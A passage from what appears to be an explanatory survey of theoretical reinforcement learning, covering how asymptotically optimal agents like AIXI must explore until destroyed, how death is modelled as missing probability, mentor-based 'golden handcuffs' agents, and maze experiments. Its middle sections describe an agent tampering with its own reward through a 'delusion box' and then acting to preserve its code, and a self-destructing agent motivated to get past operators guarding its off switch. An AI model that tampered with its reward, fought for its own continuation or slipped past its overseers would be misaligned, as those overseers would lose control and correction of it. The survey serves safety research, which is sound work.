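Discounting does not protect an impatient agent from distant dangers. With a discount factor of 0.9, a heaven 50 steps away is worth only about 0.005, so an agent on the dispenser would have no reason to set out even if it were certain of finding heaven. But the proof builds up the walk one step at a time. Heaven might follow the first step, so the agent must take that step infinitely often. After each of these first steps, heaven might follow the second, so the agent must also take the second infinitely often. Continuing in this way, the agent infinitely often reaches a point where only the fiftieth step remains, and from there heaven is worth 1.

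### Multiplying the chances of survival

The theorem follows from the lemma. If each visit to the ledge carries a 1% risk of destruction, the agent survives n visits with probability 0.99ⁿ, which is 37% after 100 visits, 0.7% after 500 and 0.004% after 1,000. Since the visits never end, the probability of surviving them all is zero. If the ledge always gave way, the first visit would destroy the agent.

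The risk has to stay above some fixed ε. If the ledge instead gets safer with use, so that the risk is 1/4 on the first visit, 1/9 on the second, 1/16 on the third and so on, the agent survives infinitely many visits with probability ½. The chance that an attempt causes a fall eventually drops below any fixed ε > 0, so the fall counts as inaccessible.

The agent still counts as optimal after its fall. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls this a serious weakness of every optimality notion that holds "almost surely".

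### Weakly optimal agents

A weakly optimal agent may keep making serious mistakes on a vanishing share of steps, so Cohen and colleagues prove a weaker theorem for this case. They call a context regular if the share of steps on which it occurs stays above some positive number in the long run. They prove that, under the No Heaven Assumption, any event either happens or stops being regularly accessible, with probability 1.

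The ledge beside the dispenser is regularly accessible to an agent that spends most of its time at the dispenser. If a gate opened the way to the ledge only at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, the agent would have 1,000 opportunities in the first million steps, but the proportion of steps with an opportunity would tend to zero. An agent could ignore them all and still be weakly optimal, but not strongly optimal.

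The published proof is incomplete for behaviours that take many steps. It shows that the agent cannot keep refusing the last step of a behaviour if that step is available on a fixed share of all time steps. But building up a walk one step at a time ensures only that such chances occur infinitely often, and their share may tend to zero. The argument still works if heaven is close enough to be worth the whole walk. For an agent with a value of 0.8 and a discount factor of 0.99, this covers walks of up to about 20 steps, including the ledge.

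Neither theorem covers agents that are optimal only in mean, which is all that Leike and colleagues proved for Thompson sampling. But the ledge example also applies to them. If such an agent had a 10% chance of staying on the dispenser and never returning to the ledge, its expected shortfall in the imagined environment would remain at least 0.02, whereas optimality in mean requires it to tend to zero.

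### When the agent is already in heaven

If the true environment does offer a value near 1, an asymptotically optimal agent could in principle recognise this and stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues remark that this would essentially freeze its policy. They state that the known asymptotically optimal agents (Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq) would keep exploring, so the theorems apply to them without the No Heaven Assumption.

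Cohen and colleagues proved earlier that Inq's predictions for every course of action become accurate, which implies that Inq must keep exploring. Suppose the dispenser gives a reward of 1 at every step and Inq never returns to the ledge after its seventh visit. One candidate environment matches the true one except that the eighth visit produces a reward of 0.5, which the true environment never gives there. Everything Inq observes at the dispenser fits both environments equally well, so if the candidate's program is ten bits longer, it keeps about a thousandth of the true environment's weight for ever. Inq's prediction for the eighth visit would then stay wrong by a fixed amount. This contradicts the earlier result, so Inq must go back, whatever its current reward.

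The claim is less obvious for Thompson sampling, where the agent takes only actions that are optimal in the environment it has drawn. If the agent already receives a reward of 1 at every step, staying put is optimal in most of the environments it is likely to draw.

### A safe agent can count as incapacitated

Rohin Shah summarised the paper in the LessWrong discussion *curiosity killed the cat and the asymptotically optimal*. He took "inaccessible" to mean that destroying the agent has become physically impossible, even for the agent itself. He thought this unlikely, so he concluded that we should expect the agent to be destroyed. Cohen and Hutter also think it unlikely that humanity will ever lose the ability to experiment.

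But the definition also covers agents that are fully functional. In an open grid with no traps, destruction is never accessible, so every agent is "incapacitated" from the start. An agent would also count as incapacitated if its operators fenced off the ledge, or if the remaining dangers were too irregular for any program to recognise an opportunity.

A one-way slide can have the same effect. Suppose one leads from the maze to a lower level with an equally good dispenser and no traps. Each time the agent explores, it is equally likely to try the ledge or the slide. Each attempt then has a 0.5% chance of a fall and a 50% chance of leaving by the slide, so the agent falls first only about 1% of the time. Otherwise, it survives unharmed and earns as much as before. The theorem holds in both cases, because it covers every event and does not determine which comes first.

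Cohen and colleagues reserve the term "dangerous environments" for those in which destruction is accessible infinitely often, for example because the agent can always reach the danger and nothing can remove it. A strongly optimal agent in such an environment is destroyed with probability 1. The proof doesn't show whether the real world is one of these environments, which is an empirical question.

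The definition of "destroyed" matters here too. If an agent is destroyed when its percepts no longer depend on its actions, then an agent that chooses heaven in the two-action problem is destroyed, even though it receives a reward of 1 at every step. Cohen and colleagues concede that any simple definition invites objections of this kind. Their own definition avoids them by relying on the reader's judgement, but it doesn't give engineers a criterion they can compute.

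### How long destruction takes

Destruction "with probability 1" need not happen by any particular time. Suppose the agent steps onto the ledge with probability 1/t at step t, which adds up to infinitely many visits. It makes about 14 visits in the first million steps and has an 87% chance of surviving them. Its chance of survival falls to 50% only around step 10³⁰. If the ledge always gave way and the agent first reached the dispenser at step 1,000, it would have only a 0.1% chance of surviving to step one million.

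Cohen and colleagues do not say how quickly destruction comes, and a general rate is hardly possible because the time depends on the algorithm and the danger. An agent with a limited working life may never come to harm. But a designer who dismisses destruction as remote cannot still rely on the agent's optimality, because that guarantee has no time limit either. Neither guarantee establishes what will happen to an agent that runs for a million steps, so its designer has to know what the algorithm does within that time.

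### Agents that can rule something out

Every step of the proof uses an environment in which one more attempt leads to heaven. An agent that can rule out such environments in advance need not make the attempt. On LessWrong, one commenter objected that the guarantee covers universes whose physical laws change tomorrow, whereas people know this won't happen and so can do well without such exhaustive exploration. Cohen replied that people are only "pretty sure" of this, and that under more realistic uncertainties they must either forgo knowledge or destroy themselves.

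The paper supports this with an example from the history of nuclear weapons. Before the Trinity test, a scientist on the Manhattan Project wondered whether the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. The team calculated that it would not, and was right. Nine years later, another nuclear explosion was more than twice as powerful as predicted because the calculation had missed a reaction. Cohen and Hutter conclude that the calculation before Trinity did not deserve complete trust. They extend their theorem to humanity as a whole, arguing that experimenting enough to be certain of approaching an understanding of the universe would be fatal.

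The example shows only that people can be wrong about which experiments are safe. Humanity doesn't have to repeat every experiment forever, whereas the agent in the proof must repeat even a test that has failed a million times, because the next attempt might be different. A scientist may treat a million failures as decisive, but then gives up the guarantee.

If such surprises are ruled out, the agent doesn't have to repeat its exploration, but exploring may still be dangerous. Suppose the agent knows that only 20 cells could hold a better dispenser, and that one visit is enough to find out whether a cell does. If each visit carries a 1% risk of destruction, the agent survives all 20 with probability 82%. If one of the cells is a trap that always closes, the agent escapes only if it finds the dispenser first. To explore safely, it must know something about where the traps are or have reason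 to believe that the dangerous cells contain nothing valuable.

Shah believes that agents can have such knowledge. He often tries unfamiliar foods, unsure whether he will like them but confident that they won't poison him. An agent with a good model could likewise explore when it is uncertain about the reward but confident that exploring will do no permanent harm. This is compatible with the theorem, because such an agent is not optimal in a world where eating suspicious-looking food leads to heaven. The agent's safety depends on its model being right about what is poisonous. Shah agrees with the paper that an agent that must never violate a safety constraint needs a mentor who already satisfies it.

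### What each side concludes

For those who trust the prior, the theorem is a reason to let a Bayesian agent stop exploring when the risk outweighs the expected gain. The researcher Wei Dai asked Cohen why the paper recommends more theory about "parenting" artificial agents instead of recommending Bayes-optimality. Cohen answered that the two go together, since the simplest agent to parent is a Bayes-optimal one. Such an agent trades off learning and safety better than an asymptotically optimal agent, but its choice depends on its prior, so the choice isn't guaranteed to be right. Parents can guide it to situations where the trade-off is less severe. Cohen's advice on exploration is "Don't do it", and he suggests having a person or another trusted entity explore instead.

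Others restrict the class of environments, usually by assuming that every mistake can be undone. Cohen and colleagues grant that their result partly justifies this assumption by showing how bleak the agent's prospects are without it, but the result also undermines work that depends on the assumption. An algorithm designed for Gaussian noise often does only slightly worse when the noise has another distribution, but an algorithm that relies on every mistake being reversible can fail catastrophically when one is not. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) allows irreparable errors but assumes that a safe fallback action is available.

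Researchers who would change the guarantee still allow dangerous environments but no longer require optimality. Cohen and colleagues took this approach when they proposed Mentee, and one of them went further in 2026.

### Golden handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) starts from the theorem that an asymptotically optimal agent must eventually try every sequence of actions. Like AIXI, the paper's agent maximises expected reward under a Bayes mixture. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as −L, far below any it will actually receive.

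Suppose L is 100 and the agent has a dispenser worth 0.8. An untried action leads to a reward of −100 for ever with probability p, and otherwise to a reward of 1 for ever. The action's expected value is 1 − 101p, which exceeds 0.8 only if p is below about 0.2%. For an ordinary agent, whose worst case is a reward of 0, the limit would be 20%. The term "golden handcuffs" refers to this effect, in which the agent has less to gain from trying anything new as it learns to expect more reward.

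This reverses the reasoning behind the Try Everything Lemma. For every environment in which the next attempt leads to heaven, there is one with a program of similar length in which it leads to hell, a reward of −100 forever. If the two have equal weight, the agent would lose about 500 times as much in hell as it would gain in heaven.

A hell could equally begin at the agent's next ordinary step on the dispenser, but the agent has more reason to fear new actions because its prior gives less weight to hells whose starting moments take longer to describe. "The first step onto the ledge" is a short description, while "the 48,213th step on the dispenser" generally needs a longer program. Ebtekar and Cohen use this to prove that the optimising policy never triggers a sufficiently simple event before a mentor has. Their bound does not get worse as the true environment becomes more complex, unlike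 the similar bound for the earlier pessimistic agent of Cohen and Hutter.

A mentor chooses the next action if the agent's estimated value drops to −1 or below. The agent also hands over to a randomly chosen mentor with probability t^(−1/3) at step t, for ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, these handovers last about 230 steps at step one million and have a 1% chance of starting at each step when no mentor is in charge. Mentors therefore still act about 70% of the time at that point. Their share falls to 26% after a billion steps and 4% after a trillion.

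In return, the agent performs nearly as well as its best mentor, or better, on all but about T^(2/3) of the first T steps, ignoring constant and slowly growing factors. For a billion steps, the exceptions number about a million, or 0.1%. Mentee and the earlier pessimistic agent had only one mentor each and no such rate. But the agent is still compared with a mentor starting from the agent's present position. Ebtekar and Cohen also accept that no agent can guarantee its own safety in fully general environments without outside guidance.

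### What would settle the dispute

Cohen and colleagues call for a guarantee stronger than matching a mentor that does not doom the agent. At the time, they knew of none that held for all computable environments. The golden handcuffs improve on matching a single mentor, but the mentors remain the benchmark. Kosoy's delegative agent has a stronger guarantee, but only for finitely many states and hypotheses, and no one has extended it to all computable environments.

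The Try Everything Lemma implies that slightly relaxing optimality would not provide the missing guarantee. An agent that must eventually stay within 0.1 of the optimal value in every computable environment still has to keep returning to the ledge, because ignoring it would leave the agent 0.2 below optimal in the environment where the next visit leads to heaven. A guarantee that protects the agent from destruction must allow it to miss some heavens forever and specify which ones.

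One commenter on LessWrong suggested comparing the agent with the best strategy from a class that excludes "just pick the absolute best answer". A strategy that would find the best answer in an environment without traps gets caught in an environment with them, so it should not set the standard. The commenter could not find a suitable class, because obvious candidates, such as all polynomial-time strategies, include some that pick the best answer by luck. Asked what weaker guarantee might be useful, Cohen replied that he did not think there was "really a good answer" and could suggest only Mentee's guarantee.

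A proof that every guarantee stronger than matching a mentor forces the agent to try everything would also settle the question. Designers would then have to choose between a mentor, a narrower class of environments and an agent that depends on its prior. The existing theorem rules out only asymptotic optimality and guarantees close to it.

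## How death is represented and what it is worth to the agent

The traps in the earlier examples give zero reward forever. Cohen and colleagues proved that thorough exploration destroys or incapacitates an agent, but they left the meaning of "destroyed" open. AIXI's mathematics already contains something that resembles death, because the probabilities AIXI assigns to all possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. Whether the agent avoids or seeks its own destruction can depend on what the missing probability represents and how much reward the agent attaches to it.

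### Why some probability goes missing

AIXI's candidate environments are programs that take in the agent's actions and output percepts, sometimes using random coin tosses. Some of these programs output a few percepts and then run forever without producing another. AIXI cannot leave them out because determining whether an arbitrary program will produce another percept is a form of the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve.

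Suppose a candidate outputs "wall" with probability 0.6 and "no wall" with probability 0.3, and otherwise gets stuck. Its probabilities add up to 0.9. A rule of this kind, whose probabilities may fall short of 1, is a semimeasure, and the missing 0.1 is its semimeasure loss. For a candidate ν, a history h and an action a,

loss(ν, h, a) = 1 − the sum of ν(e | h, a) over all percepts e.

The Bayes mixture's loss is the weighted average of its candidates' losses. If programs that are certain to get stuck at the next step have 2% of the weight, and the others have no loss, the mixture's loss is 0.02. AIXI can therefore have a positive loss even when the true environment never ends.

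Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the semimeasure loss as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. If no percept arrives, the agent's policy has nothing to respond to and the interaction stops, which they consider a natural definition of death. The definition is also flexible, because for any sequence of death probabilities there is a semimeasure with exactly those losses.

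### Death as a state that pays nothing

A designer can also model death as a state that the agent enters and never leaves, receiving the same percept at every step whatever it does. The designer then has to choose the reward in that percept. Martin and colleagues proved that if this reward is 0, the death state and the missing percept lead to the same behaviour.

Their proof starts from any environment μ with some loss and adds a new percept, "dead", with reward 0. In the new environment, every ordinary percept keeps its old probability and "dead" receives the missing probability, so the probabilities add up to 1. Once "dead" has appeared, it repeats forever. Rewards received while the agent is alive keep their probabilities, and the "dead" percepts contribute 0 to a policy's value, so every policy has the same value in both environments.

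Suppose a dispenser gives a reward of 1 at every step but kills the agent with probability 0.1 before each payment. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying there is worth

0.01 × (0.9 + 0.99 × 0.9² + 0.99² × 0.9³ + …) = 0.009 / 0.109 ≈ 0.083,

so a safe dispenser worth 0.2 is better. The result is the same whether the percepts stop or the agent enters a death state. AIXI thus behaves as if death paid 0, although its definition does not mention death.

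The equivalence depends on whether the definition of value counts rewards received before death. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) uses an older, iterative definition, which adds up the rewards of the first m steps, weights the sum by the probability of all m percepts, and lets m grow without limit. If a history ends early, this definition leaves out the rewards already received. An action that gives a reward of 1 and then ends the environment therefore has zero value, and the agent prefers an action that gives a single reward of 0.01 and lets the environment continue with no further reward. Leike points out that such an agent does not maximise expected reward. The recursive definition, which Martin and colleagues use, counts every reward the agent receives before it dies.

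### Subtracting 1 from every reward

An agent that can either stay at the dispenser worth 0.2 or take an action that certainly kills it will stay, because death is worth 0. If its designer subtracts 1 from every reward, staying is worth −0.8 and death is still worth 0, so the agent will take the fatal action.

Martin and colleagues prove two results about an agent that knows its environment. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death, as long as some other action has a positive value. If all rewards are negative, it takes a fatal action whenever one is available.

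When probabilities add up to 1, every future continues for ever, so subtracting 1 from each reward lowers the value of every policy by exactly 1 and leaves their ranking unchanged. With semimeasure loss, the subtraction affects only the steps at which the agent is still alive, so it can change the ranking.

| Option | Original value | Discounted share of the future spent alive | Value after subtracting 1 |
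|---|---|---|---|
| Safe dispenser worth 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | −0.8 |
| Dispenser that pays 1 but kills with probability 0.1 per step | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0 |
| Certain death | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The safe dispenser goes from the best option to the worst because the agent receives the penalty there forever. A designer can prevent this by adding an explicit death state and lowering its reward to −1 when lowering the other rewards. Staying at the dispenser for a reward of −0.8 is then better than dying, as it was before the rewards were lowered.

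The reward range therefore determines how the agent values death. With rewards from 0 to 1, death is the worst possible outcome, and with rewards from −1 to 0 it is the best. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using this as a safeguard against an agent that improves itself until it becomes dangerous. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it was competent enough, and nobody would have to specify a condition that a clever agent might circumvent. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent is itself a risk and that giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself is a significant design challenge. The timing is also hard to control, because an agent that can easily reach its off switch may destroy itself before it has done anything useful, while one whose operators guard the switch has a reason to learn how to get past them.

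### What survivors come to believe

An agent that does not know its environment also has to estimate how likely it is to die, and surviving distorts this estimate. Suppose the agent considers two worlds equally likely. They are identical, except that one is safe and the other kills the agent with probability 0.1 at every step. The chance of surviving 20 steps is 1 in the safe world and 0.9²⁰, or 0.122, in the dangerous one. After 20 steps, the agent's belief in the dangerous world has therefore fallen from 50% to

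0.122 / (1 + 0.122) ≈ 11%.

The agent's estimate of the risk at the next step has fallen from 5% to 1.1%, and after 44 steps it assigns a probability below 1% to being in the dangerous world. If it is in the dangerous world, the actual risk is still 10% per step.

The agent has applied Bayes' rule correctly. If many agents started out, half in each world, about 11% of those alive after 20 steps would be in the dangerous one. But the survivors in that world cannot discover their error, because only dying would be evidence for the dangerous world, and an agent cannot learn from its own death. Martin and colleagues call this an observation selection effect.

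They prove a general version by comparing a risky environment with a safe twin. The twin divides the probability of each percept by the sum of all the percept probabilities, so the 0.6 and 0.3 of the earlier example become ⅔ and ⅓. The percepts keep their relative probabilities, but the agent never dies. The weight of the risky environment relative to its twin never rises, and it falls whenever the agent survives a step that could have killed it. Seeing other robots break down does not change this, because the twin predicts those breakdowns too, and only the agent cannot die in it. If the twin's program is ten bits longer, the twin starts with about a thousandth of the risky environment's weight. At a risk of 10% per step, it catches up after 66 survived steps.

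Two further theorems concern the long run. In a safe computable environment, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step correctly tends to zero. In a risky one, the estimate also tends to zero with probability 1, because AIXI's predictions converge to those of the safe twin. This second result is little cause for concern. An agent that faces a constant 10% risk has zero chance of living forever, so no survivor reaches the limit. If an agent can live forever, the risks it faces almost certainly shrink to zero too, and its estimate is right in the end. The error after 20 or 44 steps matters more, and the comparison with the twin covers it.

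The estimates fall only for actions the agent takes. Martin and colleagues give the example of an agent that can either stay safely where it is or jump off a cliff and die. AIXI never jumps, so the true environment and an otherwise identical one in which jumping is safe predict the same experience, and their relative weights do not change. AIXI becomes sure that it will survive, but it may continue to believe that jumping would kill it.

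That belief comes from the prior, as does the belief in hell under the dogmatic prior, and AIXI has no safe way to test it. An agent that tests such beliefs loses its caution. Suppose it initially considers it equally likely that a ledge is harmless and that each visit carries a 1% risk of a fatal fall. After 100 visits without a fall, it gives the dangerous possibility a probability of only 27%. An asymptotically optimal agent has to keep returning to the ledge, and each visit it survives makes it more confident that the ledge is harmless, until it falls.

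### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, question whether the missing probability, or semimeasure loss, has anything to do with death. A program that stops producing percepts may just have no further prediction to make. They know of no strong argument that semimeasure loss tends to coincide with a chance of death, and Wyeth repeats in *AIXI with general utility functions* that the death interpretation lacks sufficient justification. A program may get stuck when nothing threatens the agent, and a program that correctly models the destruction of a robot may go on producing percepts, such as a black camera image at every step. *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI*, however, grants that a program that hangs can be viewed as death, and that AIXI may consider this likely in some cases.

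Wyeth and Hutter treat a semimeasure as an imprecise probability, which gives only a lower limit for the probability of each event. Suppose only two futures are possible, the first giving a reward of 1 at every step and the second a reward of 0.4. A model assigns the first a probability of 0.3 and the second 0.5. If the missing 0.2 is the chance of death, the expected value is 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.5. If the missing 0.2 represents ignorance, the true probability of the first future could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5, and the agent has no reason to prefer any value in that range.

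The agent still needs a single number to compare its options. Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, which for these semimeasures is the lowest expected value among all the probability distributions that respect the limits. Here the worst case assigns the missing 0.2 to the poor future:

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58.

We can also get this result by adding up what is guaranteed under the model. The agent is certain to receive at least 0.4, and it has a guaranteed probability of 0.3 of receiving the other 0.6, which adds 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, for a total of 0.58.

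If a future with reward 0 were also possible, the worst case would assign the missing probability to it, and the value would be 0.5, the same as with death. Wyeth and Hutter proved more generally that the Choquet integral equals the standard recursive value if the possible rewards include 0 and none are negative. With the usual rewards from 0 to 1, AIXI therefore behaves the same whether we interpret the missing probability as death or ignorance.

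Suppose again that rewards run from 0 to 1 and the designer subtracts 1 from each. The Choquet integral now values missing probability at the new worst case, a reward of −1 at every step. An agent that uses it values the 0.2 dispenser at −0.8 and the fatal action at −1, so it stays alive. Subtracting a constant lowers all Choquet values equally, as it does with ordinary probabilities. However, the Choquet integral never assigns missing probability a higher value than the worst possible future, so it cannot represent an agent that would rather die than continue at −0.8. Wyeth and Hutter note that the most general expected utilities under the death interpretation cannot be written as Choquet integrals.

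Assuming the worst case can make an agent less cautious than assuming death. In Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment, a safe action gives a reward of 1, and a dangerous action gives 2 but has a 50% chance each time of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The discount halves the weight of each successive step. If the end is treated as death, with zero reward afterward, always choosing the dangerous action is worth 2/3 and always choosing the safe one is worth 1, so the agent plays safe. The Choquet integral instead uses the worst case, which here is a reward of 1 at every step after the end, because no reward in this environment is lower. The dangerous policy is then worth 4/3, so the agent chooses it and, if the end really is death, has a 50% chance of dying at the first step.

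For suitable utility functions, a program can approximate the values given by the Choquet integral ever more closely from below, which is not generally possible under the death interpretation when rewards can be negative. However, Wyeth and Hutter point out that this does not directly improve the known approximations of AIXI, and they concede that ignorance does not in itself justify assuming the worst. An alternative that goes back to Ray Solomonoff is to ignore the programs that have stopped predicting and rescale the probabilities of the rest to add up to 1. In the example with two futures, this gives a value of 0.625. An agent that rescales never treats a missing percept as a danger, although it may still treat a trap that gives no reward as one.

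### Agents that try to keep their code intact

An agent can also cease to exist while its percepts continue, if something changes its program. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau studied agents whose code is part of an environment that can read and overwrite it. Their survival agent has a utility of 1 at every step on which its code is the original and 0 otherwise. Exploring helps it foresee threats, but in some environments it stops exploring. For example, suppose one of its actions may delete its program for a single step. Once the agent considers this likely enough, it never takes that action again, even if the action has since become harmless. Orseau used the same argument to show that AIXI can stop exploring too early.

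Ring and Orseau argue that an ordinary reward-seeking agent can end up behaving in the same way. They give it a "delusion box", a device that lets it rewrite its own percepts, including the reward. An agent that expects to earn r per step without the box will use it once its belief that the box exists exceeds 1/(2 − r), which is 59% when r is 0.3. The agent then sets its reward to 1 permanently. After that, it can gain only more time, and the only remaining danger is a change to its code.

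The equivalence holds for a simple case where the agent knows its environment and the only alternative program is a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to output 0. Ring and Orseau expect learning agents to behave similarly, but they call their results "statements" supported by "arguments" rather than theorems. This drive to survive does not depend on where zero lies on the reward scale. Percepts continue after the agent becomes the simpleton, so subtracting 1 from every reward lowers the value of becoming the simpleton and the value of staying intact by the same amount.

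The knowledge-seeking agent is an exception. It also needs its code, because a simpleton cannot plan experiments, but intact code does not guarantee that it will learn anything. It therefore avoids danger without making survival its only goal. It has no reason to use the delusion box, which would cut it off from the world it wants to learn about.

### An agent that cannot represent its own machinery

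AIXI has no way to represent a change to its code. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) explain in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that it interacts with the environment from outside, like a person playing a video game, and assumes that nothing in the game can overwrite its policy. One consequence, which critics call the anvil problem, is that a machine that approximated AIXI might drop an anvil on its own computer, because it gives no weight to the possibility that the computer produces its decisions. AIXI can represent an environment in which percepts or rewards stop after the anvil falls, but because it has never dropped an anvil, the weight it gives that environment depends on its prior.

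Damage that does not destroy the agent causes a different problem. In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) describes a robot cleaning up a nuclear site where radiation in some rooms flips bits in the robot's memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep returning to these rooms, each time planning to behave properly. It plans its future actions instead of predicting them, so its past failures do not make it doubt that it will carry out the plan.

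One remedy is for the agent to work out which action it should have taken at each earlier step and attribute any difference from what happened to the environment. It could then learn that the rooms interfere with its actions. *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI* suggests that evolution dealt with the same problem in humans partly through pain, which teaches people to protect their bodies whatever they believe about the mind.

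A more thorough remedy is to let the agent predict its own actions as well as its percepts. The simplest version uses AIXI's kind of prior for the whole sequence of both. Wyeth and Hutter showed that for some sequences of actions, this version fails to learn even an environment where each percept repeats the last action. They do not know whether the agent would ever choose such actions. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 solves the problem in all deterministic environments, which gives some support to treating missing probability as a gap in the predictions.

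An agent that predicts its own behaviour also needs its actual policy to be among its candidates. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses reflective oracles to achieve this for Self-AIXI. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* go further and treat themselves as part of the universe they are learning about, so evidence about similar agents is also evidence about themselves. If such a robot saw another of the same design fail in a radioactive room, it could in principle conclude that it would fail there too.

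Predicting its own actions can keep an agent from taking a good option, which Wyeth illustrates with an agent on an island. The agent could easily swim to a better island, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. AIXI would jump in, because it plans to swim. An agent that predicts its own actions may doubt that it would carry out the plan. If staying is worth 0.3, reaching the other island 0.8 and drowning 0, it jumps only if it assigns a probability of at least 37.5% to swimming, ignoring the time the trip takes. If it never jumps, it never learns whether it would have swum. Wyeth tried to prove that an agent with enough trust in itself acts almost optimally, but has since marked the theorem as broken.

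### What would decide between death and ignorance

Whether missing probability tracks real danger depends on when the programs in AIXI's prior stop. A proof that simple programs consistent with the agent's experience tend to stop mainly where its machine would break down would support interpreting missing probability as death. If they stop just as often at harmless moments, missing probability is a poor estimate of danger, and an agent that treats it as death will avoid harmless actions or, with negative rewards, pursue them as a way to die. The safeguard that Martin and colleagues propose would then be unreliable. Researchers could investigate this in a small, finite set of programs by comparing when each program stops with when the simulated machine is destroyed.

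Facts about programs cannot determine how much death should be worth to the agent. A designer can set that value by adding an explicit death state and choosing its reward, so that shifting the reward scale no longer has side effects. The designer would still have to specify which events count as death, and surviving would still lower the agent's estimate of how likely death is.

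## Experiments with hidden rewards and traps

No computer can run AIXI in full, so experimenters use approximations that plan a few steps ahead and consider a limited range of environments. Most tests use small mazes like the one in the first section. Some results agree with the theory, but an agent's planning depth and its model of the maze often matter more than the guarantee proved for it.

### Approximate AIXI in a maze

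Aslanides and colleagues ran the first experiments on most of these agents in 2017. Their standard maze is a ten-by-ten grid with one dispenser, which gives a reward of 100 with probability 0.75. The agent starts in the top left corner. It loses 1 for walking over an empty cell and 10 for bumping into a wall. Before every action, it simulates 600 possible futures of six steps each, concentrating on the promising ones. With five actions, there are 15,625 possible six-step sequences, so the agent searches only part of even this short future.

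The experimenters also had to decide which environments the agent would consider. Even with only two kinds of cell, there are about 70 billion possible six-by-six grids, so they built two narrower models by hand. In the location model, the agent knows where the walls are and how likely the dispenser is to give a reward. Only the dispenser's position is unknown, which leaves 100 candidates. In the cell-by-cell model, the agent estimates the contents of each cell separately, so it also has to learn the layout, the number of dispensers and how often each one gives a reward.

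On average over 50 runs, AIXI had practically stopped exploring by about step 150 with either model, but with the cell-by-cell model it had seen significantly more of the maze and also earned more reward. In the location model, a single reward rules out the other 99 candidates, so the agent stays where it is. The agent with the cell-by-cell model is less informed. It learns nothing about the other cells from a reward in one, so it has more to learn and may leave a dispenser to look for a better one.

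The halt at step 150 resembles Orseau's result that AIXI can stop exploring too early, but is weak evidence for that result. An agent that has found the only dispenser is right to stop. With the cell-by-cell model, a better dispenser may exist, but the agent counts only gains within six steps. It may therefore stay put because of its short planning depth rather than its beliefs.

In another test, AIXI earned less when the dispenser gave a reward every time than when it did so with probability 0.75, although a reliable dispenser should be easier to find. Aslanides and colleagues explain that one visit to a cell is enough to rule it out when the dispenser is reliable, so the agent soon has few candidates left, and a plan of only six steps rarely reaches any of them. A rival agent did much better in this maze. It acted on the first candidate in its list that it had not yet ruled out, and because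 the list began with the cells nearest the start, it searched those first.

### Why Thompson sampling did worse

Thompson sampling earned less than AIXI in these mazes, and its results varied widely between runs, even though it is asymptotically optimal in mean and AIXI is not. Aslanides and colleagues give two reasons. First, the agent draws one candidate, walks to the cell where the dispenser would be under that candidate, and waits there. This is a slow way to search, because one or two steps without a reward are strong evidence that the cell is empty. AIXI keeps moving, since each empty cell it visits makes the remaining cells more likely to hold the dispenser. Second, the agent cannot plan a route to a dispenser more than six steps away. Even without walls, only 28 of the 100 cells are within six steps of the starting corner.

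The experiment also changed how long the agent keeps each draw. In the theorem, it keeps a draw for a full effective horizon, here 459 steps, but in the maze it drew again after six. With 459 steps per draw, the agent could have reached any cell, but it would have waited there for hundreds of steps if the cell was empty. With 100 equally likely cells, it might need 50 draws, or about 23,000 steps, to find the dispenser, which the theorem allows, though what it learned from the cells it crossed would shorten the search.

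Thompson sampling has the advantage of simulating one environment instead of the whole mixture. The gap between the two agents narrowed when both had 100 milliseconds per action and planned ten steps ahead.

### Knowledge-seekers and noise

The knowledge-seeking agents behaved much as the theory predicts. With the location model, the square and Shannon agents stayed at the dispenser after finding it because its irregular rewards were the only unpredictable thing left in the maze, not because they were seeking reward. The Kullback–Leibler agent had nothing more to learn at that point and moved at random.

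With the cell-by-cell model, the Kullback–Leibler agent explored far more than the other two. In one run that Aslanides and colleagues illustrate, it found the dispenser soon after step 36. At step 172, it was ignoring the dispenser and exploring elsewhere, and by step 440 it had discovered more than 90% of the maze. It kept learning from cells it had already visited because each visit made its estimates slightly more precise. An agent that has to earn reward would lose too much of it by exploring this thoroughly.

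### Inq against the other explorers

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues added Inq to the same software and compared it with BayesExp and Thompson sampling, again over 50 runs with a planning depth of six. In ten-by-ten mazes, the three agents earned similar amounts. In twenty-by-twenty mazes, Inq and BayesExp performed about equally, and both beat Thompson sampling.

The proposed explanation for the difference is planning depth. When the Thompson sampling agent draws a dispenser location outside its planning range, it acts at random. In a twenty-by-twenty grid, at least 93% of cells are out of range from a corner. Inq and BayesExp always have a reason to visit the nearest unexplored cells, because these cells offer information within six steps.

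The experiment does not test Inq's theoretical advantage over BayesExp, which is that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal and BayesExp only weakly. This difference matters only if opportunities to explore keep arising forever, which they do not in a maze with a fixed dispenser. Cohen and colleagues remark that good exploration in a grid just means visiting new cells. The planning depth also limited Inq's expeditions to six steps, whereas the proof of its optimality uses expeditions of every length.

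### The maze with traps

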